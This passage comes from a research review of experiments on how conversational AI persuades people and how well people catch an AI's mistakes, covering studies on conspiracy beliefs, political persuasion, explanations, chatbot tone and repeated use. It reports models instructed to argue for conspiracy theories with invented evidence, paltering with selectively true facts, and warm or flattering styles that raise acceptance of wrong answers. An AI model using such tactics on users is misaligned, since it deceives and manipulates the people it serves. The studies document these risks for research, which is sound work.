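| 4: Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
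| 4: Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| 4: Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

In the first two experiments, the AI was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at debunking them, and the small differences were not statistically significant. The standard model's safeguards made no difference. Participants had read on the consent form that the information might not be accurate, but the AI still changed their beliefs.

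In the first experiment, 16% of participants changed their belief by at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it, a difference that the averages don't show. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage when people change their minds completely. The scale may explain part of the difference, because participants started at 55 on average and so had more room to move down than up.

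In the first experiment, participants rated the arguments of the misleading AI, which argued for the theory, as stronger than those of the AI that argued against it (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5). They also said the misleading AI gave them more new information (6.15 against 5.14 out of 10), but considered the two about equally unbiased. One likely reason for the higher ratings is that participants had chosen theories they found partly plausible, so the misleading AI was agreeing with them.

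Participants' trust in AI also rose more after the misleading conversation, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale compared with 0.37. The difference was small and, in the second experiment, not quite significant. The paper's pooled analysis of all four experiments contradicts this result, with slightly higher trust and better ratings for the AI that argued against the theory. Either that passage mixes up the two groups, or the later experiments reversed the pattern. It is safer to conclude that being misled did not noticeably reduce people's trust.

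### Reversing and preventing the harm

After the final ratings, the researchers told the misled participants that the AI might have used false information. A second AI then read the conversation and rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment, this correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. One participant in the second experiment began 49% sure that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour, was 99% sure after GPT-4o argued for it, and ended at 10%.

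This is encouraging, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The correction came within minutes, from someone who knew exactly what the first AI had said and could reveal that it was trying to persuade. People misled by a chatbot in ordinary life may never find out. The experiments also don't show how long the false beliefs would have lasted without correction, because the researchers could not ethically leave anyone misled.

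Telling the AI to be truthful worked better than its built-in safeguards. It cut the increase in belief from 11.9 to 4.6 points but did not significantly weaken the AI's arguments against conspiracy theories. In about 15% of the conversations where the AI was told to argue for a theory, it failed to do so, often because the accurate facts it gave led it to argue against the theory. In those conversations, belief fell by 14.4 points on average.

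Even when the AI did argue for the theory, its effect was only 64% of what it had been in the second experiment, or roughly 7.6 points. By that estimate, weaker arguments account for more than half of the total drop, and the conversations in which the AI failed to argue for the theory account for the rest. Differences between the participants probably don't explain the drop. The researchers recruited separately for the second and third experiments, and participants in the third were about 11 years younger on average, but the AI's arguments against conspiracy theories worked about equally well on both groups.

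A truthful AI could still mislead people by choosing facts that suggest a false conclusion and leaving out the context, a practice called paltering. A fact-checker that judged each claim separately could approve such a conversation, because every claim in it may be accurate.

GPT-5.2 mostly refused to mislead people, even though it was instructed to and allowed to invent evidence. It argued for the theory in only 21% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and argued against it in most of the others. Participants' belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points, and only 3.6% of the model's claims were false. Developers can therefore build a capable model that resists such instructions, but the other three models in the experiment did not resist them.

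In the fourth experiment, people also wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. When the AI argued against the theory, the proportion who would share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. When Claude or Grok argued for it, that proportion rose by fewer than 9 points, and neither increase was quite statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they say publicly than about what they privately believe. However, nobody actually published a post, so these figures reflect only what people said they would do.

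### Persuasiveness and accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study of what makes an AI persuasive. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talked with one of 19 models, which tried to change their opinion on one of 707 political issues. Most such opinions are neither true nor false, so the study measures persuasion, not whether beliefs became more accurate. The researchers also checked the AI's 466,769 factual claims and rated 81% of them as accurate.

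A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 52%. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. The effect faded more than the correction in the 2024 conspiracy experiment did, perhaps because political opinions depend on more than a few facts.

The researchers gave the models eight strategies, including telling stories and appealing to moral values. Telling the models to provide facts and evidence worked best, and was 27% more persuasive than just telling them to be as persuasive as possible. Strategies that produced more factual claims also tended to persuade more, with each additional claim adding about 0.3 points on a 100-point scale. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average. That is consistent with the idea behind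 the 2024 experiment, because a model can respond to what people tell it during the conversation even without such information.

Models that made more claims also tended to be less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The table shows the results of other changes to the model or its instructions.

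| Change | Persuasive effect, in points | Share of accurate claims, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
| Telling a model to invent information | −0.7, not significant | −2.5 |

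The first two changes made models more persuasive and less accurate, but falsehoods were not necessarily the reason they persuaded more. After controlling for the total number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that models making more inaccurate claims were more persuasive. The inaccuracy may be a by-product of making many claims quickly. In a typical condition, the AI made 5.6 claims per conversation, about 0.9 of them inaccurate. In the most persuasive conditions, it made 22.1, about 6.6 of them inaccurate. The number of accurate claims also roughly tripled, from 4.7 to 15.5, and this increase could explain the extra persuasion.

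Telling a model to invent information was a more direct test, but it made only 2.5% more of the claims inaccurate, so it could not show what large amounts of fabrication would do.

### Good evidence or claims that people cannot check

There are two main explanations for why these conversations work. The first is that people recognise and respond to good evidence when it addresses their own reasons for a belief, in which case AI conversations should favour the truth. The second is that people give in to a large number of plausible claims that they cannot check while talking, in which case the outcome depends on who instructs the AI.

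The 2024 experiment fits both explanations, because the AI's claims were numerous and almost all true. The later experiments with conspiracy believers and Republicans, in which the AI always argued against the doubtful claim, also fit both. Boissin and colleagues found that the label made no difference, which shows that the content of the conversation matters, as either explanation would predict. If a human label really does make the same chatbot more persuasive, as Ballot and colleagues found, that fits the second explanation slightly better, because people who cannot check a claim have more reason to consider who is making it.

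The results for the misleading AI are the best evidence that people cannot recognise good evidence during a conversation. Gemini made mostly false claims when arguing for conspiracy theories, yet raised belief in them by 16 points. Claude's share of false claims was about half as large, and it raised belief by 23 points. Three models are too few to show a trend, but people evidently did not penalise falsehoods much.

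The number of claims does not fully explain the results either. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to be truthful, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, almost as many as without that instruction. But its arguments for conspiracy theories lost about a third of their effect even when it complied, so the content of the claims must also have mattered.

These results would make sense if people respond to how strong the evidence would be if it were true, but cannot tell whether it is true. An AI arguing for a false theory would then gain from inventing evidence because the real evidence is weak, while an AI arguing against one would gain little because the real evidence is already good. This would also explain why permission to invent things did not help in the political experiment, where real arguments were probably available on both sides. The true side would have an advantage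 only if the AI had to be accurate. Researchers could test this explanation by keeping the number of claims constant and varying how many are true without telling participants, as in experiments that plant errors in a chatbot's answers.

Across the four experiments with conspiracy theories, people who trusted AI more were easier both to correct and to mislead. The gap in final beliefs between people whose AI argued for a conspiracy theory and people whose AI argued against it was 5.4 points wider among those whose trust in AI was one standard deviation above average. The gap was 4.2 points narrower among people who used AI more often, who were harder to persuade in either direction. Neither group showed calibrated trust, because neither was both easier to correct and harder to mislead.

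## Experiments on whether people catch an AI's mistakes

Someone who accepts every answer from a fairly accurate AI will score well without noticing a single mistake. So to test whether people catch errors, researchers look separately at their responses to the AI's right and wrong answers. Some researchers use the AI's own mistakes, and others plant errors.

Adding an explanation, a source or a warning to an answer can have two different effects. People may become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, or they may just accept more (or fewer) answers of both kinds. Psychologists separate these effects with a measure they call d′ ("d-prime"):

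d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted).

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Someone who accepts 84% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones scores about 1 − 0 = 1. A more suspicious person who accepts 50% and 16% scores about 0 − (−1) = 1. They are equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the second person has stricter standards. Someone who accepts right and wrong answers equally often scores zero. Studies of AI fact-checking rarely report d′, but the group averages they publish are enough for a rough estimate.

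### Explanations compared with search results

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test with 80 paid online workers and ChatGPT 3.5. The claims came from a game in which players use Wikipedia to write claims meant to fool each other. Each participant judged 20 claims, half of them true. One group of 16 people saw only the claims, and another also saw ten Wikipedia passages for each claim. Of the other three groups, one saw ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation, one saw its arguments for both sides, and one saw both the passages and the explanation. ChatGPT based everything it wrote on the same passages, and its verdicts were right for 78% of the claims.

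People judged 59% of claims correctly without help, 73% with the passages and 74% with ChatGPT's explanation. Reading the explanation took one minute per claim, compared with 2.5 minutes for the passages. But the explanations made people less accurate on the claims ChatGPT got wrong, which the overall averages don't show.

| What people saw | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong | d′ |
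|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 0.3 |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 0.9 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.7 |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% | 0.8 |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 1.0 |

When the explanation was wrong, people who read it did worse than people with no help. They accepted 65% of ChatGPT's wrong verdicts, and they spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. Many said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they went along with it because they knew nothing about the subject.

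This overreliance led people to make mistakes, but they would have been more accurate overall if they had accepted all of ChatGPT's verdicts, 78% of which were right. Compared with the passages, the explanations raised accuracy by 8 percentage points when ChatGPT was right and lowered it by 19 points when it was wrong. If people always responded this way, explanations would lead to more correct judgements than passages whenever ChatGPT was right more than about 70% of the time.

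Seeing arguments for both sides made people much less likely to accept a wrong verdict, but also less likely to reach the right answer when ChatGPT's verdict was correct. The d′ score hardly changed. One reason is that ChatGPT could argue convincingly for a falsehood. For example, one false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager. He was fifth according to the evidence, but ChatGPT's argument for the claim simply stated that he ranked third, which misled some participants.

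Adding the passages to the explanation gave the highest d′, but the improvement over either one alone was not statistically significant. It also took 2.7 minutes per claim, so the explanation no longer saved any time. Each person saw only about four wrong explanations, so small differences in that column of the table mean little. ChatGPT was right on 80.4% of claims when the ten passages contained all the necessary evidence, and on 67.6% when some was missing. An incomplete search therefore made ChatGPT more likely to be wrong and also left readers without some of the evidence they needed to catch the mistake.

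Participants who had only ChatGPT's explanation most often caught its mistakes by noticing that the explanation contradicted itself. This accounted for 40.7% of the cases in which they correctly overruled it. For example, ChatGPT rejected a true claim that Charles Evans Hughes, a US chief justice, died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. Its explanation then said that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. One participant remarked that the explanation seemed to agree with the claim. A model that wrote more coherently would contradict itself less often, but its remaining errors would be harder to spot.

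### Explanations that defend the answer

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a different task. The researchers asked 162 Americans to check answers that an AI had extracted from three news articles about protecting threatened animals. Each article came with five answers, such as where the study took place or what it found. The AI's own answers were all correct, so the researchers had it write plausible false versions and used these for about 30% of the answers.

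One group could open the full article, a second saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and a third saw an LLM's explanation. The paper reports how often each group was right and how often it accepted an answer. The shares of right answers accepted and wrong answers caught can be calculated from these figures and the 30% error rate.

| Aid | Seconds per correct judgement | Overall accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | d′ |
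|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 91% | 74% | 2.0 |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 84% | 81% | 1.9 |
| LLM explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 98% | 40% | 1.8 |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but people who read explanations missed about 60% of the errors. They were as confident in their judgements as the other groups. They also put more trust in the AI that had produced the answers, rating it 5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 for people with the full article and 4.3 for those with passages. The explanations increased acceptance mainly for summaries and lists, which take longer to check, and made little difference for simple answers, such as a location.

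The d′ scores are nearly the same, which suggests that the explanations mainly made people more willing to accept an answer. People who saw explanations accepted almost every right answer, but also most of the wrong ones. The passages made people slightly less willing to accept an answer. People who saw them caught the most errors but also rejected the most right answers, perhaps because three paragraphs were not always enough to confirm a complicated answer.

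Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it was correct or incorrect. In fact, they had instructed that AI to justify the answer it was given. It sometimes pointed out the error anyway, but a neutral checker would probably have done so more often. The experiment is therefore a better guide to what happens when people ask a chatbot to defend its own answer than when they ask a second system for an independent check.

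### Evidence one click away

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) found that explanations do not necessarily increase overreliance when people can easily read the evidence. The 208 participants each saw eight claims from professional fact-checking websites, with verdicts from a mid-sized open model. A score showed how certain the model was, and two clicks opened the two documents it had used, on the same page. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

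The experiment had a 3 × 2 × 2 design that varied the explanation, whether the AI's verdict was right (half were wrong), and whether its certainty was high or low. One group read why the AI had reached its verdict. Another read why it was more or less certain, with quotations from the evidence that agreed or conflicted. A third saw only the verdict and the certainty score.

| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | d′ |
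|---|---|---|---|
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 1.0 |
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.0 |
| None, certainty score only | 72.8% | 35.5% | 1.0 |

The small differences in reliance between these groups were not statistically significant. But participants rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than the score alone, so their ratings were a poor guide to whether an explanation improved their decisions. Some people found the explanations of uncertainty confusing, which might list one quotation that made the AI more certain, followed by two that made it less certain.

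Participants relied more on verdicts with higher certainty scores, using 62.6% of those scored above 50% and 46.5% of those scored lower. But the researchers had deliberately made right and wrong verdicts equally common at both levels, so paying attention to the score could not help anyone. All participants saw a score, so the experiment didn't test what would happen without one.

About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. In an earlier study by Kim and colleagues, people clicked on at least one of the links under a chatbot's answers only 22% to 28% of the time, according to Warren and colleagues. The higher rate is probably because the text was on the same page, though checking facts may also have felt more serious than answering ordinary questions. Explanations partly replaced this reading, since 55% to 57% of people who had one opened all the documents, compared with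 83% of those who didn't. People who trusted the AI more also said they used the evidence less.

None of this shows how much the evidence helped, because every group had it. Other features of the experiment may explain why people resisted wrong verdicts better than participants did in the experiment by Si and colleagues. Instead of accepting a doubtful verdict or calling it wrong, people could choose to do more research, which they never actually had to do. Half the verdicts were wrong, which may have made people suspicious. The experiment also used only two claims for each combination of correctness and certainty, so one unusual claim could have changed the results noticeably.

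Reading the evidence can also mislead people. The researchers hid the documents' sources so that participants wouldn't judge a document by a familiar name. Some participants tried to guess the source anyway, and took statistics as a sign that it was respectable. An AI could probably exploit this habit by picking out misleading statistics.

### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues ran a better test of whether evidence helps, comparing nine kinds of help with no help. They looked at the sentences on which their AI was least confident, where it was less accurate than unaided people. Each group of raters saw different parts of the AI's work, such as its search results, quotations it had selected as evidence, its reasoning, its verdict or its confidence.

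Showing the search results and selected quotations, without any reasoning or verdict, was the only combination that helped people when the AI was right without harming them when it was wrong. Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences where the AI's hidden verdict was right. Where the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 61.5% without help and 64.0% with the evidence, a difference that could be due to chance. The d′ score rose from about 0.9 to 1.2, so people became better at telling true sentences from false ones, not merely more trusting.

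Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right. When it was wrong, people did significantly worse than with no help, even though the researchers had repeatedly warned them that the AI could be mistaken. Showing only a verdict and a confidence score also lowered accuracy in those cases. A verdict alone seemed to lower it too, but that result was not statistically significant.

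Two kinds of help made no detectable difference, whether the AI was right or wrong: search results without selected quotations, and a debate in which the AI argued both that the sentence was accurate and that it was inaccurate. The search results may have made no difference because people had to find the useful parts themselves. The debate prevented overreliance, but people may have ignored it, since it contained twice as much text as any other kind of help.

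The benefit of evidence disappeared as people gained experience. In a later round with the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer improved their judgements of the difficult sentences, and showing evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence together made them worse. An aid that helps ordinary readers may therefore be useless or harmful for professional fact-checkers.

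These experiments suggest that relevant source text helps inexperienced people tell right from wrong, while an AI's reasoning mainly makes them more willing to accept its verdict. Similarly, in the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, d′ hardly changed (0.3 and 0.4) when people saw more of how the AI reached its verdict. Still, in the experiment by Si and colleagues, an explanation raised d′ from 0.3 without help to 0.7, because most people knew little about the claims and ChatGPT was usually right. And in the experiment by Irons and colleagues, d′ was not clearly higher with source passages than with LLM explanations.

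### Friendly chatbots and verification buttons

The tone of an answer can change how much people believe it, even though tone doesn't indicate whether the answer is true. *Chat but Verify*, by Liao and Sundar, tested this with 477 people who thought they were trying out a new AI health assistant. Each chose one question from a list and received false information, written in either a more or a less conversational style. People found the more conversational version more credible. The style seemed to weaken a common belief that machines are mechanical and lack human judgement.

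Some of the advice was plainly wrong, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). People found such advice more credible from a chattier AI, but the experiment does not show that most of them believed the ginger claim.

The researchers also tested a button that showed whether evidence supported the answer. One group could choose to press it, and nearly half did. A second group had to press it before continuing, a third saw only a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, and a fourth had no help. The answers became less credible only to people who pressed the button, not to those who saw just the icon.

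People who chose to check may already have been more doubtful. This problem doesn't affect the group that had to press the button. But every answer in the experiment was false, so anything that made people more suspicious would have looked helpful. To learn whether the button improves judgement, researchers would also have to offer it with true answers and see whether people still believe them.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people six difficult factual questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. A chatbot based on GPT-4.1 gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones. Its tone was neutral for some participants and warm for others, with emojis and openings such as "Amazing question!"

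The warm style roughly doubled the odds that a person would agree with a wrong answer. Someone who would otherwise have agreed half the time would now agree about two thirds of the time. The odds of agreeing with a right answer were also about 1.9 times as high, but this effect was not quite statistically significant, so Yazan and colleagues present the danger as specific to wrong answers. The simplest reading of the two results is that friendliness makes people more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong.

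### Who checks, and when

Participants in that experiment could also look things up, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Most checking was a personal habit, with 82 people visiting websites other than AI tools for all six questions and 63 doing so for none. Whether the chatbot's answer was right made no detectable difference to whether people visited other sites. They were more likely to do so if they generally distrusted chatbots or thought the question would be hard for one.

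Visiting more of these websites also did not predict better accuracy. One likely reason is that the researchers chose difficult questions and used the most common misleading answer in search results as the chatbot's wrong answer, so a quick search could seem to confirm the mistake. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues in which searching online also made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate false or misleading news articles as true. A verification tool that only sends people to a search engine may therefore be much less useful than one that shows them the relevant passage.

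People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate, but they chose whether to do so, so the tools may not explain the difference. People who trusted chatbots more were more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy was no different. People who rated their knowledge of how chatbots work higher were more often right when the chatbot was wrong, and they were not significantly less accurate when it was right. Teaching people about AI might help them tell good answers from bad ones, but this correlation can't prove it.

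### When errors are rare

The AI systems in these experiments were wrong far more often than many systems in use today. In the oldest experiment, ChatGPT's own errors affected 22% of the claims. Irons and colleagues planted errors in about 30% of the answers. The error rate was 50% in the experiments by Warren and colleagues and by Yazan and colleagues, and 100% in Liao and Sundar's. By contrast, Luna answered 93.5% of plain questions correctly in Walters and colleagues' tests.

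Frequent errors may make participants more alert than they would be at home, and telling them to judge an AI's answers probably does too. If so, the experiments overstate how many mistakes people catch in ordinary use, where they may have stopped looking for them. However, participants don't necessarily notice a high error rate when nobody tells them which answers were wrong. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, half of the chatbot's answers were false, yet people did not become significantly less likely to agree with it over the six questions. Testing whether feedback helps people learn from an AI's track record takes longer experiments.

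Which aid is best also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, five of them wrong, and people accept right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment by Irons and colleagues. The next table shows what would happen.

| Aid | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 8.7 | 1.3 | 90% |
| Three passages | 15.1 | 1.0 | 84% |
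| LLM explanation | 1.8 | 3.0 | 95% |
| Accepting everything | 0 | 5 | 95% |

The explanation now looks best, although people who read it would do no better overall than people who accepted every answer without reading anything. With full articles, people would still catch more of the AI's mistakes, but they would also reject more correct answers. By these figures, full articles are the better aid only if accepting a false answer is at least four times as harmful as rejecting a true one. That could easily be the case for advice to replace chemotherapy with ginger, but probably not for most questions about plants.

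## Experiments on repeated use

Someone who uses the same AI fact-checker for weeks could learn where it tends to go wrong. Participants in a single short experiment have little chance to do this. But regular users could also stop practising their own judgement and get worse at it. Researchers have begun to test both possibilities, and the outcome seems to depend a lot on whether people find out if the AI's verdicts and their own were correct.

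### Five conversations with one assistant

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how an AI assistant's track record changes people's reliance on it. Participants first answered 30 questions, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence. They discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, then answered them again. The adviser was usually an LLM. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to invent information. Participants knew only that the adviser might not always be correct.

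In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did. In the fifth conversation, the assistant always argued against the participant's original answer. The table shows how many people switched to the assistant's answer.

| Experiment and fifth question | Correct answers shown? | Assistant always right before | Half right | Always wrong |
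|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: participant unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: participant confident and correct | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: participant confident and correct | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4: participant confident | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |

The third experiment gives the cleanest comparison because its 420 participants, all psychology students, were randomly assigned to see the correct answers or not, whereas the first two experiments took place at different times. With feedback, people relied far more on the assistant that had been right than on the one that had been wrong. Without feedback, they relied on the assistant that had been wrong four times out of four at least as much as on the accurate one (48% versus 38%, a difference that could easily be due to chance).

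Participants had answered the fifth question in that experiment correctly, with 95% confidence on average, so everyone who switched gave up a right answer for a wrong one. The assistant misled 67% of the people who knew about its perfect record, compared with 38% of those who didn't, although following an adviser with such a record is reasonable. Feedback protected people from a bad assistant, but it also made them more likely to follow a good assistant's first mistake.

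Even feedback had a limited effect when people were unsure of their own answer. In the first experiment, 61% switched to the answer of an assistant they had just seen fail four times. This was significantly higher than the roughly 40% the researchers estimated would have switched by chance, since people who are guessing change their minds easily. These participants rated the assistant's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, so they relied on it more than their stated trust would suggest.

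People also relied heavily on the AI from the start. In the fourth experiment, which used GPT-5, 83% of people who disagreed with the AI in the first conversation adopted its answer, even though it had no track record yet. A good record may have raised reliance somewhat, but the evidence for this depends on which first conversations are used as the baseline. It is clearer that people started out relying on the AI and did so less after they saw it fail.

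People aren't always so willing to accept advice at first. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared how cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and members of the public used decision aids. Both groups rejected correct advice (about 45% and 44%) more often than they accepted incorrect advice. These results may differ from Jones and colleagues' because their assistant argued its case at length. In their third experiment, conversations changed 42% of answers overall, while a message stating only the assistant's answer changed 17%.

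### Resisting a false claim without distrusting its source

In the third experiment, participants who never saw the correct answers could still partly distinguish the assistant's true answers from its false ones. When it disagreed with them during the first four conversations, it persuaded them 81% of the time if its answer was true and 48% of the time if it was false. Yet by the fifth conversation, they relied on the always-wrong assistant as much as others relied on the always-right one.

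In the second experiment, participants rated the always-wrong assistant as having said incorrect things more often (4.0 against 3.0 out of 7), but this made no difference to how often they followed it. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

That caution may have been sensible, because people's own confident answers were a poor standard for judging an adviser. The researchers had chosen difficult questions, and 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

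The design also removed a clue that people might use elsewhere, which is how often the adviser agrees with them. Suppose a person is right on a share p of questions and an AI on a share q, and their errors are independent. They will agree on this share of questions:

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

A person who is right half the time will agree with an AI on 50% of questions however accurate the AI is, so she can't judge its accuracy by how often they agree. If she is right 70% of the time, she will agree with an AI that is right 90% of the time on 66% of questions, and with one that is right half the time on 50%. She could slowly learn something from that difference. In these experiments, participants had been right on exactly half of the first four questions and the assistant agreed with them on exactly half, so they could learn nothing about its accuracy from how often it agreed with them. People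 asking about a subject they know well could learn more this way.

Some older studies did find that people could judge advisers without seeing the correct answers. In one from 2000 that Jones and colleagues discuss, Yaniv and Kleinberger asked people to guess the years of historical events. Even someone who doesn't know the exact year of the US constitution can tell that an adviser who dates it to 1450 is unreliable. A verdict of "true" or "false" doesn't provide that kind of clue, though the explanation that comes with it might.

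The advantage of true claims over false ones also depended on how confident people were beforehand. Across the four experiments, in conversations where the track record could not distort the comparison, the LLMs persuaded 81% of people when arguing for the truth and 71% when arguing for a falsehood. The researchers estimated a gap of about 17 points for people who were 90% confident and about 1 point for those who were 50% confident. Part of the gap arose because the AI occasionally gave up defending a false answer. People mostly consult a fact-checker when they are unsure, which is when true claims have the least advantage.

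Participants' ratings of their own expertise in the subject did not predict how well they resisted the AI, but those who said they enjoyed thinking hard were somewhat more resistant. People were also more likely to switch when the assistant flattered them early in the conversation, though the researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not be the cause.

### Human advisers

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants told to argue for an assigned answer. The people being advised saw the correct answer after giving their own. Across all conversations, including those where the adviser agreed with them from the start, their final answer matched GPT-5's 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time.

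A good record made people more likely to adopt an LLM's answer but had no clear effect for human advisers. In the fifth conversation, 90% of people switched to the LLM's answer if it had always been right before, compared with 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. Nobody told participants whether their adviser was an LLM or a person. Of those talking to the LLM, 94% recognised it as an AI, but 53% of those talking to a person also thought they were talking to an AI.

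The human advisers may have earned little trust from their good records because they argued badly. Even when assigned a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 4.8% for the LLM. One supported a correct answer by saying that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall. Someone who hears that and then learns that the answer was right has little reason to credit the adviser. The result is therefore better evidence about articulate and inarticulate advisers than about people and machines, and professional fact-checkers might have done much better.

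The questions in these experiments covered physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, not news. One was whether a billiard ball is rougher than the Earth would be if shrunk to the same size. Few people have a political stake in such questions. Participants were not supposed to look anything up, earned nothing extra for being right and had only five short conversations. The assistant's errors were also deliberate, while a fact-checker's are usually accidental and scattered among correct answers. The percentages would probably differ for political headlines, but the difficulty of learning who is reliable without seeing the correct answers is more likely to apply there too.

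### Why people sometimes abandon a machine

An influential older paper seems to suggest the opposite. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people who saw an algorithm make mistakes often chose not to rely on it, even when its mistakes were smaller than their own.

In the first of their five studies, 361 people predicted how well business students had performed relative to their classmates. A statistical model predicted the same thing from the same information. First, some participants saw 15 of the model's predictions alongside the true results, some saw their own, some saw both and some saw neither. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's predictions or their own for ten more students.

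People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it outperform them. Across the five studies, the model outperformed 83% of the people who saw both its predictions and their own. Not choosing the model cost people money. Their errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's when predicting students' success, and almost twice as large when ranking US states by their number of airline passengers.

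Participants judged the model's errors more harshly than their own. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's results. People who saw only their own results did not become significantly less confident in themselves. Unrealistic expectations of the model may have contributed. In one of the airline studies, people who had seen no results expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked 6 exactly right.

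Similarly, one participant in a fact-checking study stopped using an automatic checker for the rest of the session after its first wrong verdict. In that study, *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Thinh, Du and colleagues (2026) watched 22 people check an article about the film industry with a browser extension. The extension offered the automatic checker, a chatbot, a searchable table of the underlying data and a tool for making charts.

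One participant abandoning the checker is only an anecdote, and others kept using it. But in interviews and recordings, 12 of the 22 participants showed more trust when several tools agreed and less when they conflicted. One of them lost confidence after two AI tools calculated different correlations from the same data. The participant who abandoned the checker probably lost little by doing so. On the claims the researchers had planted in the article, the checker's verdicts matched the researchers' 71% of the time, and participants' own verdicts matched 76% of the time.

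In both studies people could see the errors. Dietvorst and colleagues showed the true result after every prediction. Thinh and colleagues gave participants the data, and on 55 occasions someone made a chart after running the automatic checker. Jones and colleagues likewise found that reliance on a bad assistant fell when participants saw the correct answers, but not when the answers were hidden. The evidence on deference is therefore compatible with the evidence on aversion, because people can only react to mistakes they know about. Dietvorst and colleagues predicted that people would use algorithms more willingly when the errors went unseen.

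In Jones and colleagues' experiment, a mixed record sharply reduced people's reliance on the LLM but made no clear difference to their reliance on human advisers. Similarly, Dietvorst and colleagues' participants lost confidence in the model faster than in themselves. But reliance on the LLM started much higher, so Jones and colleagues' participants still followed an LLM with a mixed record about as often as a human with the same record (55% and 45%).

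Whether people reject a source depends on more than seeing it make mistakes. Many of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants rejected a good model, while many of Jones and colleagues' unsure participants still followed a bad assistant after four failures. The kind of decision may explain some of this difference. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants chose between two sources before seeing their next predictions, while Jones and colleagues' participants heard an argument for a particular answer and then decided. A good argument may partly make up for a bad record. In the third experiment, when participants got feedback, the always-wrong assistant changed 21% of answers when it argued for its answer and only 6% when it just stated it.

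Feedback therefore doesn't guarantee calibrated trust. Suppose a reader is right about 70% of claims and her fact-checker about 90%. If she stops using it after the first mistake she notices, she gives up about 20 percentage points of accuracy. To judge it, she needs to know how often each of them is right on different kinds of claim, and she can learn very little about that from one mistake.

### A month of fact-checking with an AI

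Repeated use might also change how well people judge news without help. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people from the United States and the United Kingdom for four weeks, with sessions at the start, middle and end.

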